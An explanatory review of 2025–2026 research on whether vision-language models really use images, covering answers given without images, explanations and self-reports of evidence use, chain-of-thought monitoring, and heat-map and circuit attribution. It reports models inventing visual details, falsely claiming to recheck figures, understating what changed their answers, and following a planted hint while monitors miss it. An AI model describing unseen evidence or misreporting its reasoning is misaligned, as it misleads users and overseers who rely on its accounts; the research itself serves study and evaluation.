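The frontier models of that period, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The invented details included medical diagnoses and licence plate numbers. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own apps than in the programming interfaces the researchers used, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question brought them back. Developers have since released new models, which may behave differently.

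Many of the answers that models give without an image are correct. Asadi and colleagues measured this on six benchmarks with the ratio

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Four models had average mirage scores of 70–80%, though some of this is luck. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-no questions about medical scans, so a model that gets 75% right with the scans and guesses without them would still have a mirage score of 50/75, or 67%. Scores also varied widely. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 (32%) right without images and 68.8% right with them, a score of about 47%.

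When GPT-5.1 was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions in 30 subjects, the ordinary prompt did better in 23 subjects and the guessing prompt in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model proceeds as if it had an image, it exploits hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. If so, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess to find questions that don't need the image will miss some. However, the researchers compared the prompts on only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for reasons, which may have affected the answers.

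A small text-only model did even better on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every frontier VLM in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is weak evidence of medical ability, because the model had practised on this style of question and the radiologists presumably had not. But it shows that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and options.

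The text-only model also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings, although it never had an X-ray. Some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. Similarly, the frontier models' descriptions of missing images were not noticeably different from their descriptions of real images. A reader therefore cannot tell from an explanation alone whether the model used the image.

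This does not mean that models ignore images when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. Their results suggest that whether models use the images depends on the task. The researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the same models got 67.1% to 72.8% right once they had the images, so the images must have helped. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they got only 15.4% to 23.2% right, about what guessing among five options would give.

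### Signs of an unused picture inside the model

These accuracy figures cannot show whether a model used the picture for one particular answer. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the internal states of open models. They asked each question with and without its image, then labelled the response that the model had given with the image:

- mirage-like, if the model gave the same answer without the image, in similar words
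- non-mirage-like, if the model expressed uncertainty without the image or said that it could not answer

They left out the remaining, ambiguous responses. They also had another model reword each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like response and another a non-mirage-like one. The two responses in each such pair share an image and nearly the same question, so a probe cannot separate them by topic.

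The researchers trained linear probes and other simple classifiers to recover the labels. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a linear probe given one response at a time was 72.0% accurate on VQA-RAD and about 57% accurate on two other benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. A probe given the difference between the two responses in a pair reached 96.0% on VQA-RAD and 76.2% to 79.4% on the others. The model's internal states therefore contain information about the label, but the higher figures require a matched pair, which someone with a single answer does not have.

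Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text without representing any visual content. In the other, it answers from an internal representation of visual content that is not in the picture. Better-written questions would reduce only the first kind. The researchers base this hypothesis on how the probes' accuracy varied between benchmarks and leave a causal test to future work.

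The labels are also only a rough guide to whether the model used the image. Suppose a model guesses "no fracture" without an X-ray, then correctly reads "no fracture" from the X-ray. If the two responses are worded similarly, the second counts as mirage-like even though the X-ray determined it. And since a response is non-mirage-like only if the model hesitates without the image, the probes may partly detect how readily a given wording gets the model to answer.

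### Saying "let me check the figure again"

Reasoning models often write that they are going back to the picture. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such statements by swapping the picture when the model made one. They prepared 800 pairs of similar pictures that differ in a detail that changes the right answer. Five volunteers who each examined 50 pairs found the relevant difference every time.

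The model first reasons about one picture. The researchers then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again", replace the picture with the other one, and let the model continue. The model processes the new picture from scratch, so its only remaining information about the old picture is in the reasoning it has already written.

In one geometry problem, a line crosses two parallel lines at 60°, and the model correctly works out that another angle is also 60°. A new picture changes the first angle to 50°, which makes the right answer 65°. After supposedly checking the figure, the model still uses 60° and keeps its old answer.

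All 15 open models in the study lost accuracy in this way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the second picture for the four models that Shi and colleagues examined most closely. "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length, and "Instruct" models are not:

| Model | Second picture on its own | After the model writes that it is checking | After a user asks it to check |
|---|---|---|---|
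| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 75.8 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 82.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 84.4 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The paper's summary gives a drop from 88.8% to 34.1% for the last model, but its detailed results list 88.8% as the accuracy on the first picture. Measured against the second picture, the drop is about 50 points instead of 55.

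Long reasoning seems to make the problem worse. On questions from one of the four sources, the largest Thinking model got 58.5% right when the researchers kept only the first quarter of its earlier reasoning, but 22.5% when they kept all of it. When it got a question wrong both before and after the swap, it usually repeated the same error (72 of 80 cases).

A request from the user restored most of the lost accuracy, although the new picture and old reasoning were unchanged. The markers that open a user's turn had little effect without a request. An unusual but meaningful warning about an image mismatch, placed in the model's own text, raised the largest Thinking model's accuracy only from 34.1% to 47.8%. So the model could still read the new picture, but writing that it was checking rarely led it to look.

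Shi and colleagues attribute this to too little attention to the image tokens. When they doubled the attention weights on those tokens, the smaller Thinking model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, which partly supports their explanation. That is still far below the 75.8% it achieved on the second picture alone, so something else must also contribute. It is unknown whether commercial models share the problem, because outsiders can't insert text into those models' responses and swap the picture partway through.

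The researchers also replaced the picture with a completely unrelated one. The largest Thinking model noticed this in 35.6% of cases after writing that it would check, and in 98.3% after a user asked it to. A model's statement that it has looked again is therefore weak evidence that it did, and does little to confirm its first description. In ordinary use, the picture does not change halfway through an answer, so the earlier description a model relies on will usually be accurate.

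The same data are good evidence that the model used the picture the first time. When it saw each picture on its own, the largest Thinking model was right on 88.8% of the first pictures and 84.4% of the second, so it must have been right on both in at least 73% of the pairs. The two pictures in a pair come with the same question but have different right answers, so a model that ignored the picture could not have reached that rate.

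### Predicting the effect of a missing input

Javadov and colleagues asked models how much each input mattered, then removed or restored the inputs to check the answers. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models on four tasks with two inputs each. Removing a whole input is cruder than a Shapley measure, which divides credit among parts of the input, but it tests the model's answer directly.

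In the first test the model has both inputs, A and B. It gives an answer and states what it would have answered from each input alone. One rule turns these answers into an attribution. If w is the answer from both inputs and aₘ is the answer from input m alone, then

δ(a, w) = {m ∈ {A, B} : aₘ = w}

The result is the set of inputs that would each have been enough alone, so an empty set means the model needed both together. The researchers apply the rule once to the answers the model predicts it would give and once to the answers it actually gives.

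Here is an invented example based on their film task, in which a model names a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster:

| Input | Answer the model says it would give | Answer it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and poster | | Crime, Drama |
| Plot alone | Crime, Drama | Drama, Romance |
| Poster alone | Drama | Crime |

By its own account, the model needed only the plot. In fact, neither input alone leads to "Crime, Drama", so it needed both.

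In the second test, the model predicts the poster's effect before seeing it. For example, given only the plot, it answers "Drama, Romance" and predicts that the poster would not change this. When the researchers add the poster, the answer becomes "Crime, Drama", so the predicted change is 0 and the actual change is 1. The model also has to state whether the plot is sufficient, and if it says yes here, it falsely reassures the user.

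Each of the ten models did each of the four tasks with either input missing, which makes 80 settings. Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of them, and in the other two the restored input changed no answers. The table gives the median rates for each task:

| Task | Inputs | Predicted change (%) | Actual change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Whether a function is odd or even | Formula, graph | 0.0 | 7.4 |
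| Maximum flow through a network | Table of capacities, drawing | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Questions about driving scenes | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8 | 28.7 |

In the two mathematical tasks, the drawing and the text contain the same information, so the problem is the same in either form. A model that predicts no change still misjudges its own performance, because most of the models read the drawings less accurately than the text.

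The backward-looking reports erred in the same direction. On the film task, they implied that the plot alone was enough in 48.8% of cases, when it was enough in 25.5%, and that both inputs were needed in 14.3%, when both were needed in 38.0%. Warnings that an input was insufficient were usually justified but rare. When models gave one on the film task, restoring the other input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But models had given a warning for a median of only 13.9% of the answers that changed.

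The film figures probably overstate how much the missing input mattered. An answer counts as changed if the model adds or drops a single genre. When the researchers tolerated small differences between the lists, the median actual change for the eight open models fell from 72.1% to 62.9%. Those models' lists also changed in a median of 59.8% of cases when the single input stayed the same but the prompt also asked for a self-report. Lists this sensitive to the prompt might change when any poster is added, relevant or not. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this sensitivity from the effect of the missing input. Adding a random film's poster would be one way to do so. The models' predictions were still wrong, whatever caused the change.

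The wording of the question also matters. A sentence in the standard prompt tells the model to repeat its answer if the missing input would add nothing, and calls this "the expected answer" in such cases. This could encourage models to predict no change, so the researchers tried four other wordings on two of the larger open models. Without that sentence, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, while the actual change in the same settings was 68.8%. Across all four tasks and the alternative wordings, the actual change was higher than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, equal in 8 and lower in 4. The models therefore underestimate the change fairly consistently, but how much they underestimate it depends heavily on how the user asks.

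Models did better at identifying where the relevant evidence was. For most of the driving questions, the dataset specifies which camera view supports the answer. When a model's self-report implied that exactly one set of views was enough, that set contained the right view in 97.3% of cases. When the same rule was applied to the model's actual answers and picked out only one set, that set was the right one in 86.9% of cases. This is encouraging for explanations that point to evidence, but a model can identify the relevant view without having used it, and Javadov and colleagues do not treat the match as proof that the model used the view.

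### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may also choose its answer before writing a chain of thought full of visual detail. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues examined this in 18 VLMs by cutting off each chain of thought after every step and measuring the probability the model gave to each answer option. Many models favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly raised its probability.

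In the smaller Qwen3-VL models, how early the model settles on an answer depends heavily on training. When free to reason at any length, the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model settled on its correct answers after a median of 0 steps, before it had written anything. The Thinking model took a median of 6 steps to settle on its correct answers but only 1 step to settle on its wrong ones, so an early choice is sometimes a mistake that the model then goes on to justify.

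In one example, a model assumed that two angles formed a straight line and added up to 180°, when the diagram showed that they were opposite each other and equal. Its remaining steps were sound arithmetic based on this misreading. In such cases, the picture may well have influenced the first choice, but the visual details in later steps cannot have influenced that choice.

Reasoning can still change answers for the better. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured this as

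net gain = share of wrong first answers corrected − share of right first answers overturned

On geometry problems with a full text description, the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model corrected 185 of 309 wrong first answers and overturned 5 of 127 right ones, a net gain of 0.56 (0.60 − 0.04). When the whole problem was in the image, it corrected 162 of 328 and overturned 16 of 108, a net gain of 0.35. Written reasoning therefore helped this model less when it had to read the whole problem from the image.

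### Judging from the chain of thought whether text or image decided

Someone who reads a model's reasoning usually cannot remove inputs and run the model again. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether the reasoning alone shows what decided the answer. Their maths problems were given only as images, and the only text with any bearing on the answer was a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer. A model that followed the hint had therefore relied on text over the visual evidence.

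The researchers kept only problems that the model usually got right without a hint, and sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without. The effect of the hint is

total effect = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

For instance, if a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 10% without it, the total effect is 50 percentage points, so the hint caused at least 50 of the 60 hinted answers in every 100 responses.

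A second VLM monitored the chains of thought as either a hint monitor or a modality monitor. The hint monitor was told about the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The modality monitor judged whether the model had based its answer on the image, without being told about the hint.

To score the monitors, the researchers used a measure that Melody Guan and colleagues had developed for text-only models. It combines two rates: how often the monitor detects an influence that was there (sensitivity), and how often it correctly reports none (specificity). Leaving aside a correction based on the total effect, the score is their product:

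monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

A perfect monitor scores 1 × 1 = 1.0, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that always reports an influence has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

Which monitor did better depended on the model. The modality monitor did better on instruction-tuned models because they mentioned the hint less often and their short reasoning often failed to support the answer. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, which was not among the options, and then chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The hint monitor found no mention of the hint and classified the model as having ignored it. The modality monitor detected that the answer did not follow from the diagram.

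The hint monitor did better on models trained to reason, and the modality monitor did worse. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking derived the correct answer, 2√3, from a diagram at length, checked it, and then gave the professor's answer of 6 instead. The modality monitor classified the answer as based on the image because nearly all of the reasoning described the diagram. Long reasoning can hide reliance on text in this way, because the few words about the hint that decide the answer are surrounded by paragraphs of accurate geometry.

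In this example, however, the monitor was at fault, not the explanation. The model wrote that its own calculation gave a different result and that it would follow the professor, so it clearly stated its reliance. The monitor was even instructed to count an answer as not based on the image if it contradicted what the model had observed there. A low score can therefore mean either that the reasoning does not reveal an influence or that the monitor misreads reasoning that does. With a different open model as the monitor, the hint scores were similar but all the modality scores were lower. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor in a smaller test with one kind of hint, so a stronger monitor may not be enough to solve the problem.

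The gap between the two monitors matters because users rarely know in advance what might have misled a model, whereas the hint monitor had that information. The modality monitor is closer to an ordinary reader's situation, and it did worst on the long chains of thought that such a reader might find most convincing.

Moving the hints from the prompt into the image changed little, except for a hint disguised as a line of debugging output that contained an option's letter. In the prompt, this hint affected most models in fewer than 10% of cases, too few for a reliable monitorability score, but in the image it had a measurable effect. A similarly indirect hint, written as a code comment, showed the same pattern. A more explicit one, which labelled the letter as the answer, worked in both places. Subtle hints may therefore influence models more in an image than in the prompt, though the evidence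 comes from only a few wordings.

Moving the hint into the image also means that a monitor must find out which part of the image determined the answer. A model that copies the hint and a model that solves the problem from the diagram both use the image, so a report that the image determined the answer would be true of both.

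## Heat maps compared with verbal explanations

In those experiments, the monitors had only the model's words to judge by. An attribution map is a heat map that scores each region of an image by its computed contribution to the answer, without relying on the model's own account. If a model cites a bird's webbed feet but the map highlights the lake behind it, a user has reason to doubt the explanation. However, the map can also misrepresent what drove the answer, and how far to trust it depends on the method used to compute its scores.

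### Attention maps

The cheapest maps use numbers that the model computes anyway. In each attention head, every token assigns a weight to each token it can draw on:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K contain a query vector and a key vector for each token, and d is the dimension of these vectors. A token gives another token more weight when its query better matches the other's key, and the weights it gives add up to 1. To draw a map, a researcher takes the weights that the answer token gives to the image tokens, averages them over heads and often over layers, and overlays them on the image.

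Image regions with more weight in an attention heat map do not necessarily contribute more to the answer. A weight only controls how much information one token takes from another, and later layers may not use that information.

Some image tokens also attract a lot of attention whatever the question is. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in ten VLMs that the key of such an "attention sink" resembles that of a text token that absorbs attention in the same way. When they removed the resemblance, the attention moved to the text token and the models' answers stayed the same. The sinks would have been bright spots on a heat map, even though the attention they received did not affect the answers. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) describes a related pattern in four VLMs, which concentrated their attention disproportionately along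 the border of the image.

### Gradient methods

Gradient methods estimate how much the answer's score would change if something inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, starts from the feature maps of one layer. Each feature map Fᵏ is a grid showing where the layer detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the answer's score y, adds the grids together and keeps the positive values:

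map = max(0, Σₖ αₖFᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Fᵏ over the grid

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. If the model is already almost certain, small changes hardly move the score, so a region that mattered can get a gradient close to zero. Integrated gradients, also from 2017, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real image x:

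IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients gives each pixel a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and for a baseline image. The scores depend on which baseline is used. If it is all black, every black pixel scores zero, even if the question is about a black cat. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites a test on image classifiers in which both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients scored low on faithfulness, while a method that combines gradients with attention across layers did best.

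A recent method of this combined kind explains single words. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, score each attention head by how much a word's score would fall if the head could not attend to certain image tokens. Blocking every head in turn for every word would take too long, so they estimate the fall:

Δ ≈ Σⱼ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ Aⱼ)

The sums run over the blocked image tokens. Aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, Gⱼ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average gradient over all tokens. Subtracting Ḡ and dividing by the remaining attention account for the weight that shifts to other tokens. For the word "sheep" in one caption, the method selected 71 of the model's 1,024 heads and built the map from them. In six VLMs, actually blocking the selected heads affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by five other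 criteria.

### Masking and Shapley values

Masking methods hide parts of the picture and run the model again, so they need no access to the model's internals. The simplest, occlusion, covers one cell at a time. It can miss evidence when the rest of the picture supports the same answer, as can editing one cited detail. RISE hides many regions at once with random masks and scores each region by the average probability of the answer over the masks that leave it visible. This takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs per map. All masking methods assume that covering part of a picture only removes information, but a grey patch may itself confuse the model.

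Shapley values, which come from game theory, average an input's contribution over every combination of the other inputs. Let N be the set of n inputs, and v(S) the probability of the answer when the model has only the inputs in S. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is what i adds to the inputs in S.

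Here is an invented example with two inputs, an image and a text:

| Inputs available | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 |
| Image only | 0.40 |
| Text only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The image adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after the text. The text adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after the image. Their Shapley values are

- image: ½(0.15 + 0.20) = 0.175
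- text: ½(0.45 + 0.50) = 0.475

The values sum to 0.65, which is the full increase from 0.25 to 0.90. The image's share is about 27%.

Shapley values split joint effects evenly, which can hide how the inputs work together. Suppose the probability is 0.90 when both inputs are present and 0.25 otherwise. Each input gets 0.325, the same as if each had added 0.325 by itself. The test by Javadov and colleagues would distinguish these cases because it records which inputs are enough on their own. Exact Shapley values also quickly become impractical to compute. An image of only 36 patches has about 69 billion subsets, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of them.

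### The deletion test

Since the methods can disagree, researchers need a way to test the maps. In the deletion test, they mask the highest-scoring regions, ask the question again, and measure how much the model's output changes. They then compare this with the change from masking the same number of random regions. If the map is accurate, masking the highest-scoring regions should change the output more.

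In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) added a module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that extracts visual information for each sub-question in the model's reasoning, and used the module's attention as a heat map. On V\* Bench, which tests fine visual detail, masking random regions of the pictures reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 77.7%, while masking the regions with the most attention reduced it to 36.5%.

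The answers clearly depended on those regions. But Zhu and colleagues trained the module partly by rewarding it when its attention matched a map from another vision model, so the result doesn't apply to the attention of ordinary VLMs. A deletion test also can't show that a map records the model's own processing. If the question is about the colour of a small bag, masking the bag will ruin the answer, so an object detector with no connection to the VLM could pass the test by drawing a map of the bag.

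The damage also depends on the questions. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing a large share of the image tokens barely lowered scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark. On such questions, even a perfect map might lead to little damage, so the random comparison has to use the same questions. According to the summary in *AnswerMap*, Xurui Song and colleagues found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026) that the faithfulness of attention also varies from input to input. Often, no attended region was necessary by itself. An average over many pictures could therefore hide a group for which the map is uninformative.

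*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) sets a stricter standard for medical images. A heat map must overlap the relevant area more than control maps do, and its high-scoring patches must affect the answer. Every VLM audited failed at least one of the three tests, but classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

### Attention and correct answers

Users might also treat a sharply focused map as a sign that the answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this with three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how spread out the attention was with its entropy,

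H = −Σₛ mₛ log mₛ

where mₛ is the share of attention on patch s, and they counted how many separate areas the attention covered. Over 3,090 questions, neither measure had a detectable relationship with correctness. The correlations were −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas.

Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. These losses come from a comparison with full images, not with randomly masked ones, so part of the loss may come from hiding that much of the image, whichever patches are hidden.

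More complex features of attention did carry some information about whether an answer was correct. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe on a single internal state reached 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5 on questions about which objects are present, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. Agreement among repeated answers was also informative. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same data, reports that when ten sampled answers all agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time.

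These results are a good reason not to treat a sharp attention map as a sign of confidence. They are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation, because a model may use exactly the region the map highlights and still misread it.

### Inputs behind the answer and inputs behind the explanation

A map can also be computed for the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that VLMs rely more on the image when they explain than when they answer comes from such a comparison, based on Shapley values. Each output token t gives every input token j a Shapley value φⱼᵗ. Parcalabescu and Frank convert these to ratios, so that all output tokens count equally, and average them over the T output tokens:

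rⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|, φⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ rⱼᵗ

They then use the averages in two measures:

- MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values for the image tokens and for the text tokens, and gives each as a share of the total.
- CC-SHAP compares the whole pattern of values for the answer with the pattern for the explanation. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The picture is divided into about as many patches as there are text tokens, so that the longer input doesn't get more credit just for its length.

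On a set of open questions about photographs, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions to the four models' answers. Its share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations. On multiple-choice questions about captions, CC-SHAP was negative for three of the models and positive for the newest, mPLUG-Owl3. On open questions, two of the other three models also had positive scores. Most of these results come from samples of 100 questions per dataset.

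CC-SHAP avoids a problem with tests that edit the input and check whether the answer changes. In one such test, a model first said that a horse was "on the sidewalk" and then said it was at a "city intersection", which was more accurate. It was unclear whether the model had changed its answer or described the same place differently. CC-SHAP doesn't require this judgment, but it is hard to say how high its score should be. A model has to use details in the image to describe them, so it is natural for an explanation to rely somewhat more on the image than the answer does.

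CC-SHAP also doesn't take into account what the explanation says. For example, the lake might lead a model to answer "waterbird", and the same image patches might lead it to write "it has webbed feet", because waterbirds usually do. The patches' contributions to the answer and to the explanation would match, so the score would be high even though the explanation names the wrong feature.

### The right region with a false description

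A model's description can also be wrong when its attention map highlights the right place. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 VLMs to compare pairs of pictures that were identical except for one to five edits, each of which changed an object's colour, moved it or removed it. For some of the failures, the researchers examined attention maps and maps of the regions that activated particular words. In some cases, the maps showed hardly any activity at the edited spot, and the model seemed to be guessing. In others, attention was on the correct object, but the text gave it the wrong attribute.

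Lv and colleagues interpret the second kind of case as post hoc rationalisation, in which a plausible story overrides the visual evidence. The maps do not establish this, because the model may have misread the object's colour and then accurately described what it registered, as in the polygon example. Changing the colour would help distinguish these possibilities.

Models on the benchmark scored higher at detecting differences than at describing them. On pairs with several edits, GLM-4.5V detected a difference 92.5% of the time but scored only 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched the actual differences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 79.7% and 40.4%. Models also contradicted themselves when asked in separate questions whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different. As the edits became harder to see, the rate of contradictions rose from 5.0% to 22.8% for GPT-4o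 and from 16.5% to 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell for several open models.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found a similar gap between where a model's layers focus and what it answers. Deep layers often focused on the region with the evidence even when the answer was wrong, and highlighting that region for the model improved accuracy. This suggests that in some of these cases the model had located the evidence but not fully used it.

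### What each can express

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which property of that part mattered. If a map highlights a stop sign, the model may have used its shape, its red colour or the letters on it, and all three are in the same place. A map also can't easily show that something is missing, or that one object is larger than another. A verbal explanation can state all of these things. A model can write that it recognised the sign by its eight sides, but the sentence alone doesn't show that the shape had any effect.

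Comparing a heat map with a verbal explanation helps most when they point to different parts of the image. If the map highlights the lake but the model cites webbed feet, the mismatch is a reason to investigate, although the map may be the one that is wrong. A match is less informative. If the map highlights the stop sign and the model cites its shape, the colour could still have produced the answer. Editing the cited property in the image tests the explanation more directly than looking at the map.

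Some heat maps also agree with the verbal explanation for a trivial reason. A map for the word "feet" in the explanation shows which regions led the model to write that word. It will usually highlight the feet, even if the model had already chosen its answer because of the lake. To check the explanation, a user needs a map for the answer.

Judging maps by whether they look sensible can also mislead. People would not expect the word "a" to depend on any part of an image, and one earlier method included a score that penalises maps for highlighting regions at such words. But Wahba and colleagues found that their maps for "a" in "a horse" already highlighted the horse, before the model had written the noun. They tested this by hiding the regions highlighted for an article and checking whether the following noun became less likely than when they hid the regions highlighted for other articles.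 If the model does prepare the noun this early, the older score would penalise faithful maps.

### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* builds a map out of the model's own answers. The method cuts the picture into rows and columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The score of the cell where row i meets column j is the product of the two probabilities of "yes":

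Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) · pⱼ(column)

For example, a cell with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09. An 8-by-8 grid takes 16 questions, compared with 65 runs for occlusion. The method needs only the probabilities of the first output token, so it also works on some commercial models. The researchers demonstrated it on GPT-6-sol.

In the deletion test, they greyed out the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the picture, for questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. The table shows how often the answer changed on questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA):

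| Source of the map | TextVQA (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradients combined with attention | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random region | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On GQA, hiding the regions with the most attention reduced performance no more than hiding random ones. The new method's lead over occlusion is less impressive than the table suggests, since it was less than one point on TextVQA for three other models. Its main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation.

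The map also helped to identify the model's false claims that an object was present. For these objects, usually no cell scored very high, and the highest cell score separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.833.

The paper's claim that the method guarantees reliance on the image holds for the locations on the map, because every strip comes with the same question and only its content differs. It doesn't hold for the model's answer to the whole picture, which comes from a separate computation. A strip may be enough by itself to produce that answer and still have had no effect on it when the rest of the picture was there. When there are two matching objects, the map also wrongly highlights the two empty cells where the row of one object crosses the column of the other.

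### Following evidence through the reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the image may affect the answer mostly through the words of that reasoning. A heat map that traces only direct contributions to the answer would miss this indirect influence. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the decisive evidence was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths, including those through the words "wearing" and "badge", raised it to second.

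Their method first estimates the direct contribution of every token to every later token, using attention weights and the information that each token passes on. If Ŵ is the table of these contributions, the total over paths of every length is

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

where γ controls how much longer paths count and I is the identity matrix. As an invented example with γ = 1, suppose the cap contributes 0.05 directly to the answer, 0.5 to "badge" and 0.3 to "wearing". If "badge" contributes 0.4 to the answer and "wearing" contributes 0.5, the cap's total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.40, eight times its direct contribution.

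The method then uses Shapley values to balance the image against the text, because earlier methods gave most of the credit to text such as option letters and punctuation. It applies the two-input formula to the logarithms of the probabilities. In the example with 0.25 and 0.90, this would make the image's share 28% instead of 27%.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with seven others on six sets of visual reasoning questions. They removed input tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original response became unlikely, then restored them in the same order and measured how quickly it recovered. Their method did best on both tests for every set. When they ranked image and text tokens together, it improved the average result by 18.0% for removal and 7.1% for restoration.

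These tests measure the likelihood of the whole response, including the reasoning. An image patch therefore gets credit for contributing to a visual detail mentioned in the reasoning, even if that detail did not affect the final answer. The method can also attribute only the answer to image patches, and checking an explanation requires this version.

### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing comes closer to naming a property and testing whether it mattered. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In each layer of the language model, the researchers substituted a transcoder for the part that processes each token separately. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce that part's output from a limited set of active features, in this case at most 48 per token. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such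 as a digit or a type of animal.

With the attention patterns held fixed, the contribution of one feature s to a later feature or output t is its activation times a connection weight:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

The contributions to t add up to its total input, so the researchers can draw a graph from the image to the answer. Human experts then group features with similar functions and label them.

In one test, the model had to complete a sentence naming the planet in a picture of Mars. The researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and the later features and the output changed to Earth. The visual features therefore had a causal effect on the output, which a heat map of the planet could not have shown. The graph for Mars also contained features for a space shuttle, although the picture didn't include one. An association like this could influence an answer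 without appearing in an explanation.

The researchers also traced how the model miscounts a hand with six fingers. Features for a typical hand strongly activated the features for "five", which outweighed weaker visual evidence for six. This may explain the counting errors on edited pictures, where models usually give the familiar number. If the model claimed to have counted five fingers, the circuit would be evidence against that explanation, but the researchers did not compare circuits with verbal explanations.

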